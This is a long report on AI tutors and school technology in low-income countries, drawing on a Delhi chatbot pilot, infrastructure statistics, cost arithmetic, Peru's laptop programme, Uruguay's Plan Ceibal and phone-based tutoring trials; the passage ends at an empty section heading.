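# AI tutoring in schools with unreliable power, few devices and weak internet: who benefits and who decides

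## What an AI tutor needs from a school, and how many schools have it

An AI tutor is teaching software that adapts its questions, hints or explanations to a pupil's answers. The older kind, adaptive software, picks the next exercise from a fixed bank based on past answers. Newer tutors run on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model writes text in reply to text, so these tutors can explain a sum in several ways or hold a conversation in English. Governments, charities and companies are trying both kinds in schools across the Global South, a loose name for the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

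An estimated 70% of ten-year-olds in developing countries cannot read and understand a simple text, according to a World Bank figure cited in *Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025). The UN Statistics Division's *Quality education* reports that 30 to 40% of teachers in sub-Saharan Africa lack the minimum qualifications set by their own countries. Software that gave every pupil practice at the right level would be very useful in such schools, but many of them lack reliable electricity and have only a few ageing devices and little or no internet. Low-income countries so far account for under 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank (2026).

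### One session, step by step

*Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes six days with a spoken-English chatbot called ChatFriend in Delhi, including what went wrong. The chatbot was used by 23 pupils in Grades 7 and 8 at four low-fee private schools. A teacher typed in the pupil's name and grade, a member of the research team handed over a tablet, and ChatFriend asked a question in speech and on the screen. The pupil held down a button while answering. The tablet sent the recording over the internet to a program that turned it into text. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, wrote a reply, a filter screened it for unsafe content, and a Google program turned it into speech for the tablet to play. All four programs ran on servers outside the school, so every exchange needed an internet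 connection.

The lesson stops if anything it depends on fails. The device needs electricity, and usually so does the router that provides the Wi-Fi. A power cut shuts off a router that plugs into the wall, even when the tablets have enough battery to keep running.

The researchers in Delhi had to bring their own tablets. Of the five schools whose principals they interviewed, only three had even a handful of working computers. One principal told them, "our lab has two working PCs and forty students." Four of the five principals thought teachers could spare thirty minutes, three times a week. If two computers ran for those ninety minutes, forty pupils working alone would each get four and a half minutes a week. In the study, each pupil typically had ten to fifteen minutes a day.

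"Connectivity drops at least twice a period," said another principal. Observers noted lag or system errors in nearly half of the sessions, and a few sessions ended early as a result. Weak school internet may not be the only cause. The researchers took the errors partly as a warning that the system might struggle with many users at once, a server problem that schools can't fix.

The last requirement is a pupil who can use the tutor. About 35% of the pupils needed someone to show them how to use the hold-to-talk button, and 20% had never logged into any online service. Nearly all of them ran into speech-recognition errors, most often with names and Hindi words. The team had instructed the language model to keep its English at school level, but its replies averaged a twelfth-grade reading level, while the pupils spoke at about a second-grade level. A text chatbot avoids the speech-recognition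 errors, but most ten-year-olds in developing countries could not read and type well enough to use it.

These schools were in a capital city, and a researcher was in the room every day to fix the microphone. A village school with neither advantage would probably lose more sessions. Companies have since released much stronger models, which should help with the mishearing and the overlong sentences but not with dropped connections. The team did not test the pupils before or after the six days, so the study provides evidence about how sessions run but not about how much English the pupils learned.

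### Four ways to deliver a tutor

Developers who work in poor countries tend to choose a delivery method by asking which links in that chain a tutor can do without. Most of what schools are trying fits one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Power | Device | Connection during the lesson | What the pupil must manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | A charged phone | Any phone, often a parent's | Mobile voice signal | Listening and speaking |
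| Messaging app | A charged smartphone | Smartphone, often a parent's | Mobile data in short bursts | Reading and typing, or recording a voice message |
| Offline software | Charge for a set of tablets or computers | Machines in the school, enough for a class | None; an occasional one for updates | Tapping and usually reading |
| Chatbot on a distant server | Device and router, all lesson long | Phone, tablet or computer | Steady internet | Reading and typing, or clear speech |

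A voice call needs the least. It works on the cheapest phone and requires no reading, whether the tutor is a person or an AI voice line. But the pupil can't see diagrams or written working, and somebody has to pay for the call.

Messaging apps, above all WhatsApp, suit patchy networks because a short message can wait until the signal returns. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha describe several tutors of this type in their study of India and Nigeria. Doubtnut, an Indian service designed for cheap smartphones and slow connections, lets pupils send in a question and get the answer as text, speech or video. Pupils still have to pay for data. A student in Cameroon told World Bank interviewers about working out how many megabytes were left before asking ChatGPT anything, for fear of wasting them on a bad answer. ProFuturo's *AI as seen by students* reports that a gigabyte there can cost up to a tenth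 of a day's income. Pupils also usually have to borrow a phone. Most of the Delhi pupils relied on a parent's, so they had their lessons in the evening, if the parent was home and willing to lend it.

An offline tutor runs on the device itself or on a machine in the school and needs no internet during lessons. India's Mindspark, an adaptive program, has an offline mode that works on basic tablets. The EkStep Foundation, an Indian charity, is making language models of only 40 to 50 megabytes for simple devices and local languages. Models this small contain far less information than those in data centres. Many offline tools store pupils' answers and send them when a connection is available. Offline tutoring depends less on the network and more on the school, which must own enough machines and keep them charged and repaired.

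A chatbot on a distant server, like Delhi's, gives pupils access to the most capable models, but the power, device, connection and server must all work for the whole lesson. In Nigeria, Srinivasan and Twinomugisha heard in every interview that power supply was a major constraint, though they held most of the interviews in Abuja and Lagos, the capital and the largest city.

### Electricity, internet and computers in schools

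The main official counts come from governments, which report them to the UNESCO Institute for Statistics. The institute's *World Education Statistics 2024* (2024) gives world figures for 2022, when the sample was more representative than in 2023. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives newer but rougher figures for the least developed countries, a UN list of the poorest states.

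| Schools | Electricity | Computers | Internet for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, primary | 78% | about half | 44% |
| World, lower secondary | 87% | 67% | 56% |
| World, upper secondary | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Least developed countries, primary | under half | about a quarter | about a quarter |

In sub-Saharan Africa, only 34% of primary schools had electricity. Worldwide, the shares of primary schools with electricity, computers and internet have each risen by about ten percentage points since 2015. Central and Southern Asia progressed fastest, and more than 80% of primary schools there now have electricity, after a rise of over thirty points.

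The UN report separates out the least developed countries instead of sorting schools by national income, so figures for whole populations show the income gap more clearly. Tech Brew's *As internet use rises, disparities remain, report finds* (2024) reports that ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, found 27% of people online in low-income countries and 93% in high-income ones. In ITU's 2026 connectivity index, which includes affordability and network coverage, low-income economies average 42 out of 100 and high-income economies 93, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain* (2026).

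In UNESCO's *SDG 4 Scorecard* for 2025, 97% of the high-income countries with data were moving fast towards their own targets for primary-school internet or had already connected every school. Among low- and lower-middle-income countries the share was below 20%, and only Bhutan, Rwanda and Uzbekistan were on track. Even if every country had met its own 2025 target, or a feasible one that UNESCO worked out for it, only 46% of primary schools in sub-Saharan Africa would have been online. Together, the national targets for 2030 would connect 85% of the world's primary schools, Østtveit and Antoninis (2026) write in *Benchmarking transforms a global goal into tangible national commitments*.

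Poorer school systems can differ widely in internet access. In India, 67.4% of schools had internet in 2025–26, up from 7.3% in 2013–14, and 69.9% had computers, according to the government's school census (Onmanorama, 2026). In Malawi, over 85% of schools have no internet, according to a report that builds on joint work by UNICEF and ITU (TechAfrica News, *Over 85% of Malawi Schools Lack Internet Access*, 2026). An Indian state could plausibly offer a messaging tutor or a server-based chatbot through its schools, but the same tool would not reach most schools in Malawi.

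Even good counts of this kind are a weak guide to whether a lesson can take place. A school with three hours of electricity in the evening counts the same as one with a steady supply all day, and a single computer in the head teacher's office can be enough for a school to count as having computers. Broken machines are a known problem in these counts. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, reported in 2026 that more than a third of schools lacked computers, a few points more than in the census. The gap may arise because NITI Aayog counted only working computers. NDTV's *Digital learning is growing, but is it reaching all schools equally* (2026) gives the finding in a passage on *functional* ones. Differences in the year of the data could also explain the gap. The national average also hides wide differences between regions.

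School officials usually supply the numbers. Our World in Data's *Share of primary schools with toilets* (2026), which covers another indicator in the same UNESCO series, warns that countries differ in what they report as "usable" or "functional". Counts of computers probably have the same problem. The poorest countries may have no recent number at all, as only about one in five low- and lower-middle-income countries has enough data on school internet to show a trend. Permission matters as much as equipment, and only one of the five Delhi schools let pupils go online during lessons.

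### Lost sessions and the price of a tablet

When AI tutoring sessions need power, internet and a working device, a school can have each of these most of the time and still be unable to run many sessions. Suppose power is available for 80% of planned sessions, a connection for 70% and a working device for 90%. If the three fail independently, only about half of the sessions can run (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504).

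Power and network often fail together, however, because a power cut also switches off the router and sometimes the phone mast. In the extreme case, the network is down during every power cut and in another 10% of sessions. Power and network are then both available for 70% of sessions, compared with 56% if they fail independently. With devices available 90% of the time, 63% of sessions run. Multiplying the separate power and network figures would therefore underestimate how many sessions this school can run.

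Treating power and network failures as independent also leads to the wrong repair. If they were independent, keeping the tablets charged through every power cut would raise the share of sessions in which a chatbot on a distant server works from 50% to 63%. Where a power cut also takes down the network, charged tablets alone don't help, because the chatbot still has no connection. Adding a battery for the router would raise the share from 63% to 81%, provided that the mast or cable outside the school stays up. Offline software needs no connection, so with charged tablets it runs in 90% of sessions in either case.

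The averages don't show which pupils miss AI lessons. If power is available for 80% of sessions, every school might lose power one day in five, or four schools in five might have steady power while the fifth has none and its pupils never get an AI lesson. Official counts record whether a school has a supply, so they can identify schools with none but are nearly useless for finding outages.

The other calculation is the yearly cost of a device per pupil, which is its price divided by the number of pupils who share it and by the number of years the school keeps it (the device refresh cycle). A 120-dollar tablet that two pupils share for three years costs 120 ÷ (2 × 3), or 20 dollars per pupil a year. Keeping it for six years, or sharing it among four pupils, halves that to 10 dollars. But when two pupils share a tablet, each gets half the time on it unless they work together. An old tablet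 needs a new battery, then a new screen, and eventually stops running current software.

Repairs and charging also add to the cost. If they come to 12 dollars a year for each tablet, they add 6 dollars per pupil, so the yearly cost per pupil is 26 dollars, or 16 if the tablet lasts twice as long. Doubling the tablet's life then saves less than 40% of the yearly cost instead of half, and less still if repair costs rise with age. Schools also have costs beyond devices, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Digital Learning Cost Calculator* has separate headings for internet, teacher training, platforms and governance. Budgets tend to miss these. Shashidhara and colleagues cite earlier research in Botswana, Namibia and Seychelles, where policymakers often underestimated the upkeep of school computers. UNESCO reached a similar conclusion about education technology in general in 2023.

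Because of such costs, the World Bank's *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education* advises ministries to begin with AI tools for teachers, which need far fewer devices, to use the hardware that schools already have, and to favour software that works offline and synchronises later. This is sensible on cost, but it leaves pupils without a tutor, at least for a while, so it meets a somewhat different need.

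### Access, skill and benefit

Even when the money is available and the sessions run, pupils can learn very different amounts, so researchers distinguish three levels of the digital divide. *Access* means having the device, power and connection, and is the only level the infrastructure figures cover. *Skill* means being able to use them. *Benefit* means gaining something worthwhile from using them, such as better reading or a better job.

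There are hardly any figures on digital skill in poor countries. Only about fifty countries provide comparable data, and most of them are high- or upper-middle-income. In the countries that do report, the median share of people online is 92%, yet only 59% of internet users have basic skills in making digital content and 57% in staying safe. Pupils who have grown up without a computer are unlikely to do better.

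The Delhi study, though small, suggests that pupils with equal access can benefit unequally. Every pupil had the same tablet and chatbot, and the researchers rated each pupil's mood and confidence daily. Some pupils grew steadily more confident, while others started well and then became discouraged, often after mishearings or delays. Five of the six Grade 7 pupils followed this more volatile pattern, compared with fewer than half of those in Grade 8. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about age from such small numbers, and a confidence rating is quite different from a test score.

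Researchers need tests and a comparison group to measure benefit properly. In a randomised trial, they assign pupils, classes or schools to a programme by lot and compare them with the rest. They usually report the result in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. The same gain in marks is therefore larger in SD among pupils who start at a similar level than among a mixed group. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils fall within one SD of the average, and a gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

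The most useful figure for a ministry is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average gain among everyone offered a programme, whether or not they attended. If half the pupils offered an after-school tutor attend and gain 0.3 SD, and the rest gain nothing, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.15 SD. This figure already accounts for absences and lost sessions, but it holds only for the conditions of the trial. If researchers supplied the tablets, the generator and the technician, the result applies to schools that have all three.

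The economists David Evans and Fei Yuan collected 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (2022). The median effect on learning in the randomised trials was 0.10 standard deviations (SD), so a programme with a gain of that size is ordinary. Small studies produced larger and more erratic effects than big ones, and most trials of AI tutors so far have been small. A gain of 0.3 SD from a short pilot therefore deserves interest and a second, larger trial.

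To compare costs, economists often convert gains into learning-adjusted years of schooling, which scale a year of schooling by how much pupils learn in it. One common method divides the gain by what a pupil learns in a year of good schooling. If that is 0.8 SD, a gain of 0.10 SD equals an eighth of a year. The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha report that a six-week chatbot pilot in Nigeria's Edo state raised scores by about 0.3 SD. They equate this with nearly two years of typical learning, which implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 SD a year. Against the 0.8 SD benchmark, the same gain equals a little over four months of a twelve-month year.

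If two pupils share the 120-dollar tablet for three years and each gains the median 0.10 SD every year, 100 dollars spent on tablets buys about 0.6 of a learning-adjusted year. Using the tablets for six years would double that. If half the sessions fail and the gain shrinks in proportion, the figure is back at 0.6 even with six years of use. These figures leave out the cost of repairs, training and electricity.

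## Peru: laptops for every pupil, and what happened as they aged

Estimates of how long school devices last are usually guesses, but Peru has ten years of figures on one very large fleet. In 2008 its government began giving small laptops to rural primary pupils under a programme called One Laptop per Child. The laptops had no tutor of any kind, but they went to the sort of school where AI tutors now have to work. Researchers tracked what pupils learned and how many laptops were left.

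### The idea and the purchase

One Laptop per Child grew out of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a team around Nicholas Negroponte designed the XO, a cheap, sturdy, low-power laptop. In 2005 they promised it for 100 dollars, but governments ended up paying about 200. The foundation behind the project wanted every pupil aged 6 to 12 to own a laptop and every teacher to have one. The machines would connect to each other or to the internet and run free and open software.

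The programme was based on constructionism, the idea that children learn by building and exploring things for themselves more than by memorising facts. Peru's education ministry expected pupils who researched, wrote and made things on the laptops to become better learners in general and to get better school results. Del Mastro Vecchione (2012), in *Evaluación de diseño y ejecución de presupuesto*, an evaluation for Peru's finance ministry, found that the education ministry had targets for schools equipped and teachers trained, but none for how often teachers used the laptops in lessons. This was a gap in the ministry's reasoning, because delivering laptops could only raise test scores if teachers used them in lessons.

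Peru became the largest buyer in the world, with 902,000 laptops. By 2012 the ministry had delivered 583,106 of them, mostly to primary schools. Spending from 2007 to 2011 came to about 545 million soles (roughly 190 million dollars), more than 90% of it on equipment. In 2008 Peru spent about 438 dollars on each primary pupil, and one laptop cost nearly half that amount.

The ministry in Lima chose to start with small schools in the poorest rural areas, where it gave each pupil a laptop. In 2010 it turned to shared sets for larger and often urban schools. The laptops did not always reach the poorest areas. In a 2011 national survey, 83% of primary schools had received laptops, but only 35% had in Loreto, an Amazon region on the ministry's priority list.

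### What the schools lacked

*OLPC in Peru*, Derndorfer's first-hand report from the programme's early years, describes schools that received laptops before they could run them. Almost 5% had no electricity. Others counted as electrified because they had a single socket in the head teacher's office, which can't charge several dozen laptops. The ministry bought 45,000 solar panels, but many of these schools are in regions with long rainy seasons, and Del Mastro Vecchione found that the panels did not give the chargers enough power.

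Only 1.4% of the schools had internet, so teachers couldn't download the ministry's lesson guides. Neither the teachers nor the trainer Derndorfer met knew the guides existed. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and 39 programs, including a word processor, games, and tools for music and drawing. None of the programs taught the mathematics or language curriculum step by step.

Teachers received 40 hours of training in one week. Many had never used a computer, so they spent much of the week learning to switch on the laptop, charge it and type, which left little time for learning how to teach with it. In most cases the ministry trained one teacher per school and relied on that person to train the others, but these technology posts were temporary and their holders often moved on. Teachers who did use the laptops mostly had pupils copy text from the blackboard into the word processor.

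### What pupils learned

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports the first large randomised trial of the programme. The researchers started from the ministry's list of poor rural schools with electricity and drew lots within groups of similar schools. The final sample had 209 schools that received laptops in 2009 and 110 that did not. About 15 months after delivery, the first group had 1.18 computers per pupil and the second had 0.12. Hardly any school in either group had internet.

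The laptops had practically no effect on mathematics and language. The average gain was 0.003 SD, and the trial ruled out a gain of more than 0.11 SD. That limit is close to the median effect of education programmes in poorer countries, so this trial alone could not rule out a typical gain.

Pupils with laptops did somewhat better on three tests of general mental skills. They scored 0.11 SD higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which the pupil picks the piece that completes a pattern. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eighteen. Their gains in word-finding and in speed at matching symbols to numbers were 0.13 and 0.09 SD, and these could more easily be chance. The three gains average about five months of normal progress.

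In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils had used a computer at school, against 26% in the comparison schools. According to the laptops' logs, about 45% of the programs pupils opened were standard ones such as word processors and browsers, 18% were games and 14% were for music. Time spent on homework and reading did not change, despite the 200 e-books. Only about 40% of pupils took the laptop home in a given week. The ministry allowed this but would not replace badly damaged or stolen machines, so many schools kept the laptops locked up, and some parents preferred this.

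*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teachers had simply needed more time. It followed 531 other rural schools from the same lottery, 296 with laptops and 235 without, through national exams, school censuses and enrolment records up to 2019. Second-grade exam results from 2009 to 2016 showed no clear pattern of improvement. This time the researchers could rule out average gains of more than 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading, which are less than half of a typical effect.

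In a small sign of harm, the share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was one percentage point lower in the laptop schools than in the others, where it was 86.9%. The 2024 draft also suggested that fewer pupils in the laptop schools finished school on time, but in the published version, Cueto and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect on completing primary or secondary school, secondary test scores or university enrolment.

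In 2013 the team also surveyed 140 of the schools. Pupils with laptops were 0.40 SD better at operating an XO, perhaps slightly better on an ordinary computer, and no better at using the internet. The reasoning gain from the first trial mostly disappeared, and the remaining effect of 0.05 SD on the pattern test was indistinguishable from zero. Teachers in the comparison schools used computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and those in the laptop schools for only about 0.8 hours more, a difference that could be due to chance.

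One weakness of the follow-up is that the comparison schools also received laptops. The government began sending them in 2011, and by 2013 these schools had about one for every four pupils, which could hide part of an effect. However, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto and colleagues, 2026) reports the same findings for the earlier years and for older pupils, where the difference in laptop access between the groups was larger.

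Internet access may have done more than the laptops. Cueto and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leah Lakdawala and two co-authors, who compared Peruvian primary schools before and after they went online. Gains were 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. The schools that got internet were not chosen at random, so other differences between schools could explain some of the gains.

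### How a fleet of devices wears out

The battery is usually the first part to fail. Rechargeable batteries hold less charge every year, and a laptop with a dead one works only while plugged in, which is no use to a class with one socket. Teachers told Del Mastro Vecchione that the most common faults were in batteries, screens and keyboards, and that there were no replacements, so they moved the good batteries from laptop to laptop.

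A teacher who couldn't fix a laptop was meant to pass it to the local education office, which could pass it to the regional office and finally to a workshop in Lima. Getting it from a remote school to the local office might alone take weeks or months. Local offices often had no spare parts, and new stock from Lima often took more than three months to arrive. Many schools stopped reporting faults because they didn't know whom to contact.

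The software also failed. Teachers had to reinstall the system when it broke, renew the key that activated the laptop, and reset its date and time. Repairs required a USB stick, which many teachers lacked, and commands in English. Jeff Patzer, a software engineer who repaired laptops in remote parts of Peru, told the American radio station WFAE (2012) that he spent most of his time travelling between villages by bus and on foot, often only to reinstall software. Some villages were two or three days away.

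Tablets also age in a way that the XO mostly did not, because its programs came installed and ran offline. After some years, a tablet's maker stops updating the operating system, and app developers then drop support for the old version. A tutor may stop updating, and if someone resets the tablet, they may be unable to reinstall it. A chatbot on a distant server is the most vulnerable, since its owner can require a newer app at any time. An offline tutor can keep running on an old tablet, but without corrections or security fixes.

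Cristia and colleagues found that after 15 months, 13% of the laptops in Peru had broken down at some point, while only 0.3% had been stolen. Schools got about half of the broken ones working again, which left around 6% out of action, a loss of roughly 5% a year.

The school census makes it possible to estimate laptop losses over a longer period. Cueto and colleagues report that laptop schools still had about one XO per pupil in 2019, but enrolment in these schools had almost halved, so keeping that ratio took far fewer laptops.

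| Year | Pupils per school | XO laptops per pupil | XO laptops per school (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 62 | 1.06 | 66 |
| 2012 | 48 | 1.15 | 55 |
| 2014 | 41 | 1.15 | 48 |
| 2016 | 38 | 1.11 | 42 |
| 2019 | 35 | 1.03 | 36 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is only approximate. By that estimate, a typical school lost about 45% of its laptops in ten years, or 6% a year, close to the rate in the first 15 months. Breakage and loss explain much of this, though some laptops may have left with pupils or moved to other schools. The number of working laptops was probably lower still, since head teachers may count broken ones kept in storage.

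Laptop use can drop sharply while most of the machines still work. In the 2011 survey, 90% of the laptops in one-teacher schools worked, but teachers used them in only 16% of those schools. Cristia and colleagues found much higher use in their trial a year earlier. The trial schools were larger, nearly all had electricity, and about 70% of the teachers had attended the training, so the most isolated schools probably did much worse than the trial suggests. Derndorfer reports that use often fell sharply two or three months after delivery, as the novelty wore off.

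Official support was also short-lived. In July 2012 *Peru's ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (eSchool News) reported that the ministry would keep replacing broken laptops and would extend rural internet. Five months later Del Mastro Vecchione wrote that batteries and parts were unavailable and that the programme's activities had ended that year. The programme's former head, on the discussion site EduTechDebate, blamed politicians' habit of stopping what their predecessors had begun, and said that laptop programmes in general were not doomed. His point about continuity is fair, but over 90% of the money had already been spent on equipment while he was still in charge.

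Replacing only the lost laptops would have been fairly cheap. If a school with one 200-dollar laptop per pupil loses 6% of them a year, replacements cost about 12 dollars per pupil a year, before batteries and repairs. Replacing every laptop every four years costs 50 dollars per pupil a year, about 11% of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in 2008. The cheaper policy keeps the number of laptops steady, but most of them will be old.

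### Uruguay's Plan Ceibal

Uruguay adopted the same laptop in 2007 and set up a separate organisation, Plan Ceibal, to supply devices and internet access. In Peru, a small directorate in the education ministry ran the laptop programme as one of several projects. Uruguay soon covered every public primary school. It also recorded the serial number of each child's laptop so that it could disable stolen machines remotely, while Peru recorded only which batch went to which school.

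Uruguay had an easier job. Derndorfer notes that Peru has about eight times the population and seven times the land, with mountains and jungle that make roads, power lines and repairs expensive. Still, a permanent body can plan to replace devices, which is not possible with a one-off purchase. Levy Yeyati, Robano and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI in Education* that Ceibal has maintained near-universal access to devices and connections for over 18 years. Four of the five authors work at Ceibal, so their account may be optimistic, but the contrast with Peru's 2019 figures is large enough to hold even if it is somewhat overstated.

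Better upkeep did not guarantee better schooling. Cueto and colleagues cite research by María Lucía Yanguas, who compared age groups in Uruguay that had more or less exposure to the laptops and found no effect on secondary enrolment, graduation or entry to higher education. An earlier study of 27 schools found gains in mathematics and language. Neither study assigned the laptops at random.

Because nearly everyone in Uruguay has a device, Ceibal's data can show differences in how people use one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked at activity on its platforms and at lessons in a programme on computational thinking, the skill of breaking a problem into steps that a computer can follow. Women teachers and girls made more use of tools for preparing lessons and for structured practice, while men and boys dominated the more open-ended, exploratory ones. The researchers expect a similar split with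 generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots that produce new text or images, with some users handing it routine work and others using it to extend what they can do. This forecast is based largely on older digital tools, and it concerns use rather than learning.

The researchers also designed a randomised trial of a classroom chatbot that explains set topics and comments on pupils' answers. Teachers can review, edit or reject what it writes, and limits on time and attempts are meant to keep pupils from relying on it. Poor attendance may limit the benefit even in a country with working devices, such as Uruguay, where 59% of pupils were chronically absent in 2023.

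### What carries over to AI tutors

Peru's test results are weak evidence about whether AI tutors work, because an XO could not assess whether a pupil had understood a sum, choose an easier one or explain a mistake. Cristia and colleagues suggested adaptive software as a more promising use of school computers. In a later review in *Education Technology*, Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025) found the most consistent gains from such software. They treat AI tutors as an extension of adaptive software that may also give wrong explanations or too much help.

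An AI tutor on a tablet needs the same charging, spare batteries and access to repairs as a word processor on an XO, and hardly any of these schools could have used an online chatbot. Better software may give teachers more reason to keep the machines running, but they would still need the parts to do it.

The lesson about staffing also applies to AI tutoring. Singh and colleagues report that some of the largest and most consistent gains came from programmes that paid someone to run the computer sessions, fix logins and hardware, and keep pupils on task. Peru's temporary technology teachers had some of these duties, but they had little time and no job security. Employing such staff adds to the cost of an AI tutor.

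Singh and colleagues recommend checking within a few weeks what share of planned sessions took place and how many minutes each pupil practised, before paying for a long trial to measure learning. In Peru, a check in the first two months could have missed the problem. A ministry would need to repeat it after the novelty has worn off, and again when the first batteries fail.

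## Tutoring by ordinary phone call: human tutors and AI voice lines

Lessons by phone avoid the repair problem that Peru ran into, because they use phones that families already own, charge and replace when they break. In low-income countries, more than 70% of households have a mobile phone and fewer than 15% have internet, as Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues note in *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries* (2026).

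The best-tested phone tutoring programme is ConnectEd, which the charity Youth Impact developed in Botswana with human tutors. Several organisations are now trying to offer AI tutoring by phone, but so far they have much less evidence that pupils learn from it.

### One lesson by phone

ConnectEd teaches addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, in that order. *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical week. The family receives a text message with problems at all four levels, such as 14 + 46 or how many apples are left when someone gives away 11 out of 32. The tutor then calls the parent at an agreed time, and the parent hands the phone to the child or switches on the speaker.

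The tutor spends about 20 minutes on one operation. A child who can add but not subtract works on subtraction. The tutor explains the method in three or four steps, then solves a few problems with the child. The call ends with a checkpoint question. If the child gets it right, the next lesson is on multiplication. If not, the tutor teaches subtraction again. Adaptive software chooses lessons in the same way, but here a person explains them.

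The programme usually lasts eight weeks, and the tutor pays for the calls. Lessons can continue after a disaster. A typhoon destroyed 4,000 classrooms in the Philippines during a trial, yet children in the affected families attended 7.39 sessions on average, compared with 7.45 for the others.

### The first trial, in Botswana

Youth Impact, then called Young 1ove, collected over 10,000 phone numbers from schools in four of Botswana's ten regions just before the schools closed in 2020, according to *Practical lessons for phone-based assessments of learning*. The researchers then compared families assigned by lottery to get weekly texts, both texts and calls, or neither.

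Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng (2022) report in *Experimental evidence on learning using low-tech when school is out* that texts and calls together raised numeracy by 0.12 SD. That is about the usual gain for an education programme in a poorer country, but this one was cheap. The researchers put the gain at 0.89 SD per 100 dollars, which implies a cost of roughly 13 dollars per child. *Limiting Learning Loss using Phone-based Programming during Covid-19 in Botswana*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that the share of pupils who could not do any of the four arithmetic operations fell by 31%. Texts alone had no clear effect. J-PAL also reports that in a later study in Botswana, recorded video lessons sent over WhatsApp added nothing to the calls.

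### Five more countries

Between December 2020 and July 2022, Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues repeated the trial with 16,936 households in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Most of the children were in Grades 3 to 5, and only 7% could solve a two-digit division problem at the start. In Kenya, where pupils were further ahead, the programme enrolled pupils in Grades 1 and 2. The table gives the gains in standard deviations (SD) from the 2023 version of the paper.

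| Country | Who made the calls | Schools during the trial | Texts only | Texts and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Class teachers in a low-cost private chain | Closed, then reopened | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Nepal | Government teachers or charity tutors | Closed, then open on and off | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| India (Telangana) | Teachers from the pupils' schools | Partly closed | not tested | 0.21 |
| Philippines | Government teachers or tutors hired by a research charity | Closed | 0.09 | 0.45 |
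| Uganda | A charity's community volunteers | Closed | 0.21 | 0.89 |

In the 2026 paper, the average gain is 0.32 SD from texts and calls, about three times the median for education programmes, and 0.08 SD from texts alone. The gain from texts and calls varies tenfold between countries. Kenya's gain was a little below the median. In Uganda, 48% of Grade 4 pupils who got calls could divide at the end, compared with 10% of those who got none.

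One explanation is that Ugandan and Filipino schools had been closed for well over a year, so the comparison children were learning very little. Another is that the tutors improved from trial to trial. They taught at the child's correct level 51% of the time in Nepal, 65% in the Philippines and 82% in Uganda. The trials can't separate the two explanations, because they covered so few countries and both factors moved together, and the researchers advise caution. A ministry that plans calls alongside normal lessons should probably expect a gain closer to Kenya's or Nepal's than to Uganda's.

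Testers rang the children a few months after the programme, allowed two minutes per problem, and marked an answer correct only if the child could explain it. They reached about three-quarters of the families they tried, with no difference between groups. The test covered almost exactly what the tutors had taught, but correct answers on fractions, which the tutors had not taught, also rose by 6 percentage points. Several of the researchers work for Youth Impact or for organisations that delivered the calls.

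Texts and calls cost about 11 dollars per child, so 100 dollars reaches nine children. If 0.8 SD counts as one learning-adjusted year, a gain of 0.32 SD is 0.4 of a year per child, or 3.6 years for the nine children together. This puts the programme among the ten most cost-effective of 150 that economists have compared in this way. At the same cost per child, 100 dollars would produce about one learning-adjusted year with the gain found in Kenya and about ten with the gain found in Uganda. The conversion counts progress in four arithmetic operations as progress in everything a school teaches.

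Tutors' time limits how far the programme can grow. A full-time tutor had about 20 pupils. The Agency Fund, which works with Youth Impact, estimates that each completed session takes another 30 to 40 minutes to schedule. At that rate, a tutor with 20 pupils would spend under seven hours a week teaching and ten to thirteen hours arranging calls.

### Government teachers and charity staff

Programmes that work when a charity runs them often stop working when a government takes over, so researchers tested phone tutoring by both charity tutors and government teachers in Nepal and the Philippines. They measured gains in arithmetic operations, where moving from adding to subtracting counts as one. Children called by government teachers gained 0.40 of an operation, and those called by charity tutors gained 0.30. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that government teachers did worse.

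In Nepal the researchers also randomly chose half of 301 eligible and interested government teachers to make calls. Afterwards, these teachers were 9 percentage points more likely than the others to say they fitted feedback to each pupil's level, and 16 points more likely to say they would choose teaching again. Both figures are self-reported.

A trial with 4,399 primary pupils in Sierra Leone had a different result (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023, *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*). Private-school teachers made 59% of the planned calls and government teachers 41%, but neither group raised scores in mathematics or language. The teachers worked from a script about the latest radio lesson, and about a third of the children they called had not listened to any educational radio.

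Angrist and colleagues think the calls failed because the teachers did not adjust them to each child's level. Crawfurd and colleagues also consider two other explanations. Primary school teachers may be less skilled at phone tutoring than charity staff or university students, but later results from Nepal and the Philippines count against that. The Sierra Leone programme may also have included less motivated families, because it tried to reach every pupil on its lists, while families in the successful trials had agreed to take part. But Crawfurd and colleagues found little sign that gains varied with parents' characteristics, which makes the failure to adjust calls to each child's level the more convincing explanation.

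### Who the calls miss

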